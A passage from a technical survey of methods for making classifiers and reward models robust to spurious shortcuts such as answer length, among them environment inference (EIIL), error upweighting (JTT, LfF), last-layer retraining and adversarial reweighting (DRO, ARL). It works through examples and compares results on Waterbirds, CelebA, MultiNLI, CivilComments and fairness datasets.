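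This gain has no equivalent in preference data. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a margin of zero on every pair, so all the contributions are zero. A classifier that always picks answer A would split the pairs by which answer won, and as we saw, this split is useless when the order of the answers is random.

### When the reference model learns the right feature

Creager and colleagues tested how much EIIL depends on its reference model by varying the label noise (the share of wrong labels) in CMNIST. Colour matched the recorded label in 85% of training images at every noise level. The digit's shape matched it in 75% of images at the standard noise level of 25%, and in more as the noise fell, so shape was the better predictor when noise was below 15%.

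Above 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM trained with environment labels. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, ordinary training performed well and EIIL failed, because the reference model had learned shape. Its mistakes were therefore images on which shape disagreed with the label, so the final step discarded shape. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a hand-coded classifier that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

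A simpler experiment gave the same result. The task was to predict a number from causal and spurious features, and each reference model used a fixed mixture of the two. EIIL found useful environments only when the mixture was mostly spurious features.

This makes EIIL risky to use on a reward model that is already fairly good. If better data or a larger network has led the reference model to rank responses by accuracy rather than length when the two conflict, EIIL can make the final model worse than the reference model. The developer would need to know which feature caused the mistakes, which is hard to check without environment or group labels.

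Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, show how easily the wrong reference model can be selected. They reran EIIL on Waterbirds, choosing settings on validation data with the same mixture of groups as the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 68.6% for EIIL and 72.8% for ERM, so the gain from the original experiment disappeared. EIIL's result varied by about five points between runs. Training the reference model for 500 steps instead of 100 raised EIIL's validation score from 94.7% to 95.8% but led to much worse test results.

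EIIL was also tested on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Many labels can be guessed from the second sentence alone, so a model can use its wording as a shortcut. On the 16% of examples where this shortcut confidently pointed to the wrong label, accuracy was 52.6% with ERM and 51.7% with EIIL. Even IRM given ideal environments reached only 56.9%, about four points above ERM. EIIL's lack of improvement is discouraging because this shortcut arose naturally during data collection, as length bias does in preference data.

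### Making the reference model more biased

One response to these failures is to push the reference model towards the shortcut on purpose. Developers can do this by replacing the usual loss with generalised cross-entropy,

(1 − pᵠ)/q,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the assignment probabilities above. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by pᵠ. For a preference pair with q = 0.7, the factor is 0.91 at a margin of 2 but only 0.23 at a margin of −2. The model therefore learns mainly from pairs it already ranks correctly, and pairs that contradict its early habits have little influence.

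A further refinement trains the reference model only on the examples currently in its own environment. After each epoch, it moves examples that are hard for the model into the other environment and easy ones back. This keeps the model from memorising exceptions to the shortcut. The method can also work when the stable feature is the better predictor overall, if the network learns the shortcut first. It still depends on a biased reference model but no longer relies on ordinary training to produce one.

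The constant q can matter a great deal. Creager and colleagues tried Learning from Failure, an upweighting method that uses the same loss, on CMNIST. Its test accuracy was 90.0% at q = 0.7 and 30.6% with q close to zero. But at q = 0.7 its training accuracy was only 15.0%, because it had learned to predict the opposite of what colour suggested. This worked on the test set because the link between colour and label was reversed there.

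XRM creates the bias with two networks. Each trains on a random half of the data and learns to imitate the other's confident mistakes on examples the other has not seen. Pezeshki and colleagues select the networks' settings by the number of imitated mistakes, which requires no group labels. Because XRM uses mistakes on unseen examples, it can still have mistakes to use when a network fits its own half perfectly.

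### Doing without a biased reference model

*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (HRM; Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses no reference model and instead alternates between two steps. The first clusters examples by how their features relate to the label, with a separate predictive rule for each cluster. The second learns which features keep the same relation to the label across clusters. The clustering step then uses the remaining, unstable features, which should make the next set of clusters more distinct.

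In one simulation, the training data came from two sources in a ratio of 95 to 5, and the strength of a spurious correlation varied across ten test environments. The average error was 0.510 for ERM, 0.507 for EIIL, 0.449 for HRM and 0.456 for IRM, which had the source labels. EIIL barely improved on ERM, evidently because the environments it inferred did not expose the spurious correlation.

HRM keeps or drops individual input variables, so it suits tables with columns such as age and income better than written answers, which have no separate variable for accuracy. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to features that a network has to extract. Its method, KerHRM, describes each example by how the network's output would change if each weight changed slightly, then separates stable from unstable directions in that space. On a version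 of CMNIST with 20% label noise and 5,000 training images, KerHRM reached 64.8% test accuracy, compared with 54.2% for EIIL and 28.2% for HRM.

However, KerHRM requires a lot of computation, and its results can be unstable. Huang and colleagues measured 58.0% for KerHRM on their hardest CMNIST test, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points across runs. They left KerHRM out of their experiments with large pretrained networks because of the computation it requires, and reward models usually start from networks much larger than those.

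Their own method, EDNIL, is more practical for such models. It trains a network with a shared body and several output heads, one for each environment. Each example goes to the head that predicts its label best. One loss term makes the heads more distinct. Another prevents the environments from simply matching the labels, and without it, accuracy on census data with a reversed shortcut fell from 77.5% to 41.3%. A third uses the IRM model, which trains in alternation with this network, to keep stable features out of the split.

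EDNIL starts from an ERM model, but its results depend less on how long that model has trained. In the experiments where EIIL failed to improve on ERM, EDNIL reached 78.6% on the worst Waterbirds group and 54.5% on the difficult SNLI examples. On CMNIST with 20% label noise, it still worked when colour agreed with the label in only 70% of the training images and shape was the better predictor. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not follow the causal structure the method assumes, in which the label influences the spurious features.

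The length-and-accuracy example shows why this assumption is still needed. One head could learn to prefer the longer answer and another the shorter one, and every pair would then fit one of the two heads perfectly. The same would be true if one head preferred the more accurate answer and the other the less accurate one. Either division can reduce to zero the loss term that makes the heads distinct, so the division EDNIL finds depends on its starting point, its other loss terms and which feature the network learns more easily.

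## Does training again on misclassified examples help neglected groups?

Error upweighting gives the examples a first model misclassified extra weight in ordinary training, whereas EIIL makes an environment out of them. Upweighting raises worst-group accuracy on standard image and text benchmarks, sometimes by more than 30 points. However, part of the gain comes from correcting class imbalance, which preference pairs in random order don't have.

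### Training two models side by side

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed in *Learning from Failure* that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended feature. They assigned a colour to each handwritten digit and gave 99% of the training images their digit's colour. A network trained on these images to name the digit reached only 50.3% accuracy on images in which digit and colour were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the pairing. When the task was to name the colour instead, the pairing made almost no difference (99.97% compared with 100%).

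They also noticed that when a shortcut is harmful, the loss on examples that fit it falls quickly to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rises at first and starts to fall only later.

Learning from Failure (LfF) makes use of both observations by training two networks at the same time. The first uses generalised cross-entropy, the loss described earlier that makes a model concentrate on examples it already finds easy. The second uses the ordinary loss, but multiplies each example's loss by

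W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D),

where ℓ_B is the biased network's current loss on the example and ℓ_D is the second network's. The weight is close to 1 when the biased network does much worse than the second one, and close to 0 when it does much better.

Suppose the biased reward model ranks the answers in preference pairs by length, with margins of ±1.73, while the second model still gives every answer the same score. A pair in which the longer answer won has a weight of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.69) = 0.19. A pair in which it lost has a weight of 1.90/(1.90 + 0.69) = 0.73, which is 3.9 times as much. If the biased model's confidence increases until its margins are ±3, this ratio rises to 12.4. The strength of the correction therefore depends on the biased model's confidence, which the developer controls only indirectly.

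LfF needs the deliberate bias. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with the standard loss, the second network reached 49.9% accuracy on the coloured digits, no better than ordinary training. With generalised cross-entropy, it reached 74.0%. They also tested LfF on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for predicting blond hair. On photographs that contradict the shortcut, LfF raised accuracy from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%.

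### Training twice in sequence

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, drops the artificial bias and the joint training:

1. Train a reference model with ERM for a small number of epochs, T.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which every example from the error set appears λ times and every other example appears once.
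4. Train the final model on this new set with ERM.

As with EIIL, training of the reference model has to stop early, because a network that fits every training example would leave the error set empty. Unlike the weights in adversarial reweighting, the error set then stays fixed throughout the second run.

For a reward model, the error set consists of the pairs with negative margins. If the reference model in the length-and-accuracy example ranks by length, these are the 15% of pairs in which the longer answer lost. Counting them λ times reduces the share of pairs in which length agrees with the label from 85% to 85/(85 + 15λ). The share for accuracy stays at 75%, since it is the same inside and outside the error set. A final model that can use both features learns the margin

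1.10 × accuracy + (1.73 − ln λ) × length.

| λ | Length agrees with label after upweighting | Coefficient of length | Pairs ranked correctly when the longer answer won | Pairs ranked correctly when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 85% | 1.73 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 65% | 0.64 | 75% | 75% |
| 17/3 (about 5.7) | 50% | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 36% | −0.57 | 75% | 75% |
| 20 | 22% | −1.26 | 0% | 100% |

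Once λ exceeds 17/9 (about 1.9), the model prefers the more accurate answer whenever accuracy and length conflict. At 17/3, length carries no information about which answer is preferred, and above that, the shorter answer is more likely to be the preferred one. Above 17, the model prefers the shorter answer even when the longer one is more accurate.

Every λ between 1.9 and 17 gives the same accuracy on both groups, but the scores differ. Given two equally accurate answers, the model trained with λ = 3 scores the longer one higher, while the model trained with λ = 10 scores the shorter one higher. This difference can't show up in pairwise accuracy on this table, but it would affect which answer the reward model picks from a larger set.

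Overshooting also happens in practice. The LfF model that Creager and colleagues trained on CMNIST predicted the opposite of what colour suggested, as in the last row of the table.

The right λ depends on how closely the error set matches the shortcut's failures. The match was looser for the Qwen reward model that Zhao and colleagues tested, where agreement with length was 36% among the model's errors and 64% elsewhere. With that split, length would stop being informative at a λ of about 2.3, and a λ of 5.7 would push such a model towards short answers.

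### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with other methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a shortcut for predicting that the sentences contradict each other. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | LfF | JTT | Group DRO (with group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
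| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 91.2% / 78.0% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 85.1% / 77.2% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 80.8% / 70.2% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 92.5% / 58.8% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. JTT lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points across the four datasets and by 7.6 points on CelebA, where group DRO lowered it by only 2.7. Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, so these results depend on some labels that a developer with pooled data would not have.

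ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 72.6% in the JTT paper but 60.3% in the EIIL paper. Liu and colleagues also tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy and stopped its training at the best point, while Creager and colleagues took their settings from earlier work and trained for 300 epochs without early stopping. These choices can matter more than the robustness method. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM scored 60.0% on the worst Waterbirds group with standard settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% when they stopped training after a small fixed number of epochs. On CivilComments, the JTT paper used BERT and the EIIL paper used the smaller DistilBERT.

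Comparing JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds directly with EIIL's 78.7% is therefore misleading. Group DRO also scored lower in the EIIL paper (84.6%) than in the JTT paper (91.4%). Within its own paper, each method closed about three quarters of the gap between standard training and group DRO.

Results for JTT itself vary too. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) list it at 85.6% on Waterbirds, 75.6% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI figure is almost the same as the 67.4% they obtained with ordinary training on the same training set.

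### What the error sets contained

Liu and colleagues used the withheld group labels to check which examples JTT had upweighted. In the table, recall is the share of the worst group that was in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that came from the worst group. The size of the error set can be calculated from the other three figures.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Recall | Precision | Approximate size of error set |
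|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5% of the data |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 31% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 11% |

The error sets included most of the worst group's examples but consisted mainly of examples from other groups. On MultiNLI, where JTT closed the smallest part of the gap, the error set contained nearly a third of the data, and worst-group examples were only about twice as common in it as in the data overall.

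On Waterbirds, about half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, which fit the shortcut. The reference model probably missed them because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

The misclassified waterbirds on water help explain how JTT could use λ = 100 on Waterbirds without reversing the correlation between background and label. The published figures imply that the two still agreed in about 60% of the upweighted data. Without the waterbirds on water, upweighting the other errors would have reversed the correlation. Preference pairs in random order have no rare class to supply such examples, so a value of λ that works on Waterbirds is a poor guide for a reward model.

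Class imbalance mattered even more on CivilComments. Toxic comments that mentioned any of the eight identities appeared in the error set at about 8.5 times their normal rate, while non-toxic comments that mentioned them were almost absent. With λ = 6, JTT therefore came close to balancing the two classes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simple class balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. So CivilComments is the least informative dataset about preference data, even though it is the one where JTT closed most of the gap.

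Liu and colleagues tested whether the individual examples mattered by replacing every example in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, which kept the number from each group unchanged. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. This suggests that JTT works by changing group proportions, as in the worked example, rather than by finding especially informative images.

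But the proportions of all four groups matter, including the two that fit the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy dropped substantially when the replacements only had to match on whether the background agreed with the label. A simpler method that used the true labels to upweight all examples contradicting the shortcut reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT. The CelebA result suggests that much of JTT's gain on images came from something other than upweighting those examples. With respect to length, preference pairs fall into only two groups, so upweighting the pairs that contradict the shortcut is the whole correction.

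### Retraining only the last layer

JTT trains a whole network twice, and the second run depends on the first. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) object in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* that such methods add settings that developers must retune for every dataset, and that a failed first stage spoils the second.

Later methods keep most of the first network. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness to changes in data sources, an ERM-trained network often learns the intended features as well as the shortcut, but its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) therefore retrains only that layer, on a small dataset in which the shortcut does not hold. A reward model usually ends in a linear layer that turns features into a score, so applying DFR to it would amount to logistic regression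 on feature differences. In the length-and-accuracy example, DFR would have to change only two coefficients.

Retraining works best on examples the network has not seen. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) trained a network on 70% of the Waterbirds training data, then applied group DRO to its last layer using the other 30%. Worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, against 75.2% when they used the same data for both steps. Their explanation is that a network already has a very low loss on examples it has memorised, so the last layer learns little from them. But their method needs group labels for the 30% used in retraining, whereas JTT uses group labels only to choose settings.

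LaBonte and colleagues tried the retraining step without group labels. One of their methods, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), picks a small number of held-out examples and adjusts the last layer on those. These can be examples that a model gets wrong, or examples on which an early-stopped model and the fully trained model disagree most. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
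|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer, all held-out data | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last layer, all held-out data with balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF, early-stopped model's errors | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| SELF, disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
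| DFR, with group labels | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The Waterbirds column makes every method that retrains the last layer look better than it is, because each type of bird appears equally often on land and water in the held-out data. On CelebA and CivilComments, balancing the classes accounts for a large part of the improvement, and retraining on random examples works about as well as retraining on misclassified ones, or better.

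MultiNLI is the closest match to preference data because its classes are balanced from the start. The choice of examples clearly matters here, since training again on misclassified examples gave 73.3%, compared with 65.0% for random examples and 69.2% for ERM. This is better evidence for error upweighting than the larger gains on the other datasets, although LaBonte and colleagues still used a small set of group labels to choose SELF's settings.

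On CivilComments, by contrast, selecting errors gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.8% and selecting disagreements gave 79.1%. JTT assumes that an early-stopped model does badly on the worst group and that further training improves accuracy on that group. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on this dataset instead fell as training went on. Disagreement between the two models can reveal neglected examples whichever model relies more on the shortcut, and they prove this for a simple linear model. For a known shortcut such as length, developers of reward models could check whether further training helps or hurts by tracking accuracy on the pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

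### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that last-layer retraining has since become a dominant design. They consider selecting examples by high loss fragile even when all labels are correct, because different training runs select different examples. Wrong labels make the problem worse, because mislabeled examples also have high losses.

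*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out further limits of reweighting the last layer. A very small group doesn't cover the variety of cases it stands for, however heavily its examples are weighted, and having several shortcuts at once makes the groups smaller. This is a realistic concern for reward models, which may respond to length, flattery and tone together. Three such shortcuts, each of which can agree or disagree with the label, divide the pairs into eight groups.

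Some researchers have recently looked for a better signal than errors. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags examples by how sensitive a fully trained model is to changes in the input, so it doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment. On Waterbirds, retraining with the flagged examples raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the larger groups fell by only one or two points. The method flagged about twice as many examples as the minority groups contain, which supports the view that missing neglected examples does more harm than including some others. However, the result comes from a single run on one dataset.

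Jo and colleagues avoid both the reference model and the retraining. Their method, POTER, first builds a reference set from validation examples, with extra weight on the minority groups. It then matches the training data to this set in the way that minimizes a total penalty, where the penalty for matching two examples depends on the distance between their features. For each training example i, a number fᵢ measures how much the total penalty would rise if the example had more weight. POTER trains one model with weights proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. Examples that resemble the reference set therefore count more, whatever their loss. POTER needs validation data with correct labels and known groups to build the reference set.

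## How do adversarially chosen weights protect groups nobody has named?

Unlike JTT, adversarial reweighting updates its weights throughout training and comes with a guarantee. If a developer specifies the smallest group size to protect, minimising a suitable worst-case loss limits the loss of every group at least that large, including groups nobody has thought of. The guarantee is easy to prove, but a reward model that has learned nothing can also meet it.

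### Two definitions of the worst case

The simplest worst-case loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss of the worst α fraction of the examples. As a reweighting problem, it is

CVaR(α) = max over q: Σᵢ qᵢ · ℓᵢ, where Σᵢ qᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn).

Each example can count at most 1/α times as much as in ordinary training. With α = 0.2, the weighted loss is highest when the 20% of examples with the highest losses get a weight of 5 and the rest get 0. Any group that makes up at least 20% of the data has a mean loss no higher than the mean loss of those examples, however the group is defined.

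In the length-and-accuracy example, ordinary training leaves a loss of 2.89 on pairs where the chosen answer is shorter and less accurate, 1.06 where it is shorter but more accurate, 0.42 where it is longer but less accurate, and 0.06 where it is longer and more accurate. The 15% of pairs with the highest loss are exactly those in which the longer answer was rejected, so CVaR at α = 0.15 equals that group's mean loss of 1.52. The bound is looser for the 25% of pairs in which the more accurate answer was rejected, because CVaR at α = 0.25 is 1.08 while the group's mean loss is 0.79.

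*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses a chi-square ball instead of a cap on each weight. If L is the factor by which a new distribution multiplies an example's probability, the ball of radius r contains every distribution for which the average of (L − 1)² over the pooled data is at most r. A few examples can therefore have very large weights if most of the others keep weights close to their original ones.

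The proof that the ball covers unnamed groups is short. If a group makes up a share α of the pool, no kind of example can be more than 1/α times as common in the group as in the pool. This ratio, L, is therefore between 0 and 1/α, so (L − 1)² is at most (1/α − 1)² for any group of up to half the pool. For a group that makes up 20% of the pool, this gives a radius of 16.

A smaller radius of 4 is enough for groups that make up 20% of the data. L averages 1 and never exceeds 5, so L² averages at most 5 and (L − 1)² averages at most 4. In general, a radius of 1/α − 1 covers every group that makes up a fraction α of the data. A radius of 16 covers groups as small as 5.9%, so a developer who uses it for groups of 20% is training against a much harsher worst case than necessary.

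Hashimoto and colleagues train on the chi-square ball by choosing a cut-off η and minimising the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)². Examples with a loss below η get no weight, and the weight of the others grows with their loss. With η = 0.5 in the length-and-accuracy example, only the pairs in which the longer answer lost would get any weight at first. Those with a loss of 2.89 would get 4.3 times the weight of those with a loss of 1.06, whereas CVaR at α = 0.15 would weight them equally.

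### What the guarantee costs on preference pairs

Lowering the worst-case loss doesn't necessarily correct a shortcut. For the four-cell table, we can calculate the reward model that minimises CVaR at each α.

| α | Largest possible weight | Coefficient of accuracy | Coefficient of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 1 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 or less | 3.3 or more | 0 | 0 |

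At α = 0.3, the best reward model gives every answer the same score. The adversary can pick all the pairs in which the longer answer lost and match each kind with an equal number of its opposites. Pairs where only accuracy predicts the winner are then as common as pairs where only length does, and pairs where both do are as common as pairs where neither does. Any score difference that helps on one pair hurts at least as much on its opposite, so the model does best with equal scores, which give a loss of 0.69 on every pair. The guarantee still holds, but the model is useless because it can't rank answers. A chi-square ball gives the same result at any radius above about 1.3, and covering groups that make up 20% of the data takes a radius of 4.

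Accuracy does not become more important than length at any value of α. With a cap of 2 on the weights, the adversary can reduce length's agreement with the label from 85% to 70%, and accuracy's from 75% to 50%. Length is therefore the safer feature by this measure, which is correct in the length story but wrong in the accuracy story. Group DRO with the right labels would have chosen accuracy.

Real answers have many more features than this, so a real reward model has more ways to lower the worst-case loss. The table shows what happens when the remaining errors are unpredictable. Hashimoto and colleagues expect their bound to be tight when everyone in a group has a similar loss. The bound is loose when a group that does well on average contains a few examples with very high losses, because training then concentrates on those examples. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional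 Stability* (2026) similarly criticizes balls defined by KL divergence because unrelated corruptions of the data determine the worst case, so the bound is not very informative about what happens when the mix of demographic groups changes.

### When neglected users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues had another reason to limit the worst group's loss. If people stop using a system that serves them badly, the next model has less data from them and may serve them even worse. In their model of this process, the expected number of users from group k in the next round is

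(current users) × ν(loss of group k) + (new users),

where ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises.

Ordinary training can turn a fair starting point into an unfair one, even when groups start at equal size. Suppose half the users want the answer −1 and half want 1, the loss is the squared distance from the system's answer, and a share e^(−loss) of each group stays. An answer of 0 gives both groups the same loss. If a random fluctuation makes one group slightly larger, minimising the average loss moves the answer towards that group. More of its members then stay and fewer of the others do, so the next update moves the answer further in the same direction. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balance at 0 is unstable here, and the system ends up near one group's preferred answer.

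They also prove that if every group's loss stays below a threshold in each round, no group shrinks below the size that the DRO bound assumes. The threshold depends on how users respond to losses, which a developer rarely knows.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that a single linear classifier could serve well, although the best classifier for one group was only 50% accurate on the other. Under ordinary training, the minority's accuracy usually dropped sharply after about 300 rounds, whereas DRO kept it at about 80%. When they reduced the minority to 1% of the data, its accuracy under DRO was still 75%.

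Their main experiment used text autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Online participants retyped ten tweets from one of the two sets, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. DRO raised median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

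The experiment measured real reactions, but Hashimoto and colleagues assigned participants to a dialect and used their answers to simulate how user numbers would change. The experiment is therefore better evidence that DRO improved the suggestions than that DRO would keep a minority of users from leaving over time. A similar feedback loop could affect a reward model if its developer kept collecting preferences from users and dissatisfied users stopped providing them.

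### Weights from a second network

CVaR and the chi-square ball let the adversary pick any examples with high losses, even if they have nothing else in common. Adversarially Reweighted Learning (ARL) restricts that choice. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) train a second network to set each example's weight from its input and label, without using its group. The network can raise the weight of "low-income applicants with a positive label", for instance, but not of scattered examples that no simple rule describes. Lahoti and colleagues call a group computationally identifiable if some function in a chosen family can pick out its members from the input and label.

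The two networks compete over

minimise over θ, maximise over φ: Σᵢ λφ(xᵢ, yᵢ) · ℓ(hθ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where hθ is the main model and the weights are

λφ(xᵢ, yᵢ) = 1 + n · fφ(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ fφ(xⱼ, yⱼ).

The second network's output, fφ, is between 0 and 1. Dividing by the sum prevents the network from raising the loss by increasing every weight, and adding 1 keeps every example in the training set. Training alternates between the two networks. A more complex second network can describe smaller regions but may start to pick out individual outliers. Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear one worked best on their small datasets.

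Later methods restrict the adversary in other ways. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), the adversary is a generative model of the data that must stay close to the training distribution. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) uses a neural network to set the weights directly. It reports more resilience to noise than DRO without such a network, but the method requires training a second model. *AGRO* (2022) trains a network to assign each example a probability of belonging to each of several groups, so that the worst group's loss is as high as possible. These groups can overlap, which suits data with more than one shortcut.

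### One round on the length-and-accuracy example

We can apply ARL's formula to a reward model that ranks by length alone, with margins of ±1.73. Its loss is 1.90 on the 15% of pairs in which the longer answer lost and 0.16 on the rest. The second network raises the weighted loss most by outputting 1 for those 15% and 0 for the rest, which gives them weights of 1 + 1/0.15 = 7.67 and 1, respectively.

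This overshoots, just as JTT does with the same upweighting factor. Length now agrees with the label in only 42.5% of the weighted data, so a reward model fully trained on these weights would penalize length, with the margin 1.10 × accuracy − 0.30 × length. Any region, however small, receives more than half of the total weight if the second network flags all of it. With JTT, a developer could choose a smaller upweighting factor.

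A second round could undo the first, because the highest loss, 1.62, is now on the pairs in which the longer but less accurate answer won. If the second network can distinguish these pairs from the others, it gives them a weight of 5.71, and retraining produces the margin 0.23 × accuracy + 2.61 × length. The reward model then relies on length even more than before.

In practice both networks change gradually, so the point at which neither can gain by changing is more informative. This point depends on what the second network can see:

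| Features visible to the second network, besides the label | Coefficient of accuracy | Coefficient of length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.10 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1.73 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If the second network's only input is length, the weights settle at 6.67 for the pairs in which the longer answer lost and 1.18 for the others. Length then no longer predicts which answer was preferred, and the reward model still relies on accuracy, as a developer would want in the accuracy story. But the choice to give the second network length and not accuracy supplies information that the pooled data lack. If both features are inputs, every answer gets the same score, as with CVaR at a small α.

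Lahoti and colleagues found that ARL generally did better when the second network had access to the label. With preference pairs in random order, the label is essential, because it's impossible to tell from answers A and B alone whether the longer one lost. Even with the label, a linear network can't represent whether the longer answer won if it receives the length difference and the winner as separate inputs. Its input must be the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer.

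### Results on three fairness datasets

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on predicting incomes above $50,000 from census records (Adult), passing the bar exam from law students' records (LSAC) and rearrest within two years from criminal records (COMPAS). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The first four rows give the lowest AUC among groups defined by race and sex. The last two show how accurately a linear model could predict race and sex from the other features and the label.

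| | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| DRO, tuned as Hashimoto and colleagues recommend | 0.843 | 0.638 | 0.572 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| ARL | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy of predicting race | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy of predicting sex | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

ARL improved the lowest AUC on Adult and LSAC but not on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues think this is because race is much harder to predict on COMPAS, so the second network can't find the groups that need more weight. Restricting the weights to describable regions also limits the damage when this happens. DRO has no such restriction, and Lahoti and colleagues suspect it concentrated on wrongly labelled examples in COMPAS.

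This explanation fits the pattern for race, but not all of the results. The suspected noise in COMPAS labels can't explain why DRO also did badly on LSAC, and sex was easier to predict on COMPAS than on LSAC. Accuracy also depends on group size. If 90% of the people in a dataset belonged to one group, always guessing that group would be 90% accurate. The paper's NeurIPS 2020 meta-review described a clear explanation of the COMPAS result as "of critical importance".

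Class imbalance also contributed to the gain on Adult, as it did to JTT's gains on several benchmarks. Only 23% of the examples are labeled high-income, and ARL gave all of them a high weight, including those the main model already classified correctly. AUC in the smallest group rose from 0.875 under ordinary training to 0.942 with ARL. It reached 0.883 when examples were weighted by the rarity of their group alone, and 0.932 when they were weighted by the rarity of their group and label together. Adjusting for the label could therefore have produced much of the improvement, but it doesn't help with preference pairs in random order.

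### When the shortcut reverses

The original Adult experiment tests whether a model performs well for all groups when the test data resemble the training data. Creager and colleagues built a harder version, Adult-Confounded, in which the relationship between group membership and income reverses between training and testing. In the training data, 94% of the men and 6% of the women have a high income. In the test data, the percentages are swapped. A model that predicted income from sex alone would be right 94% of the time in training and 6% in testing.

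Test accuracy was 31.1% for ERM, 61.3% for ARL and 78.8% for EIIL. ARL evidently reduced the reliance on group membership without group labels, but EIIL reduced it further. All three figures are optimistic because Creager and colleagues allowed 20 evaluations on the test data for choosing each method's settings.

Part of EIIL's advantage comes from weighting. IRM gives each environment equal importance, so each example in a small environment counts for more. With the inferred environments but no IRM penalty, accuracy was 69.2%, so fixed weights based on a reference model's behaviour did better than ARL's changing weights. Adding the penalty for unstable features raised accuracy to 79.8% in the same experiment. With random environments, accuracy was 17.6%.

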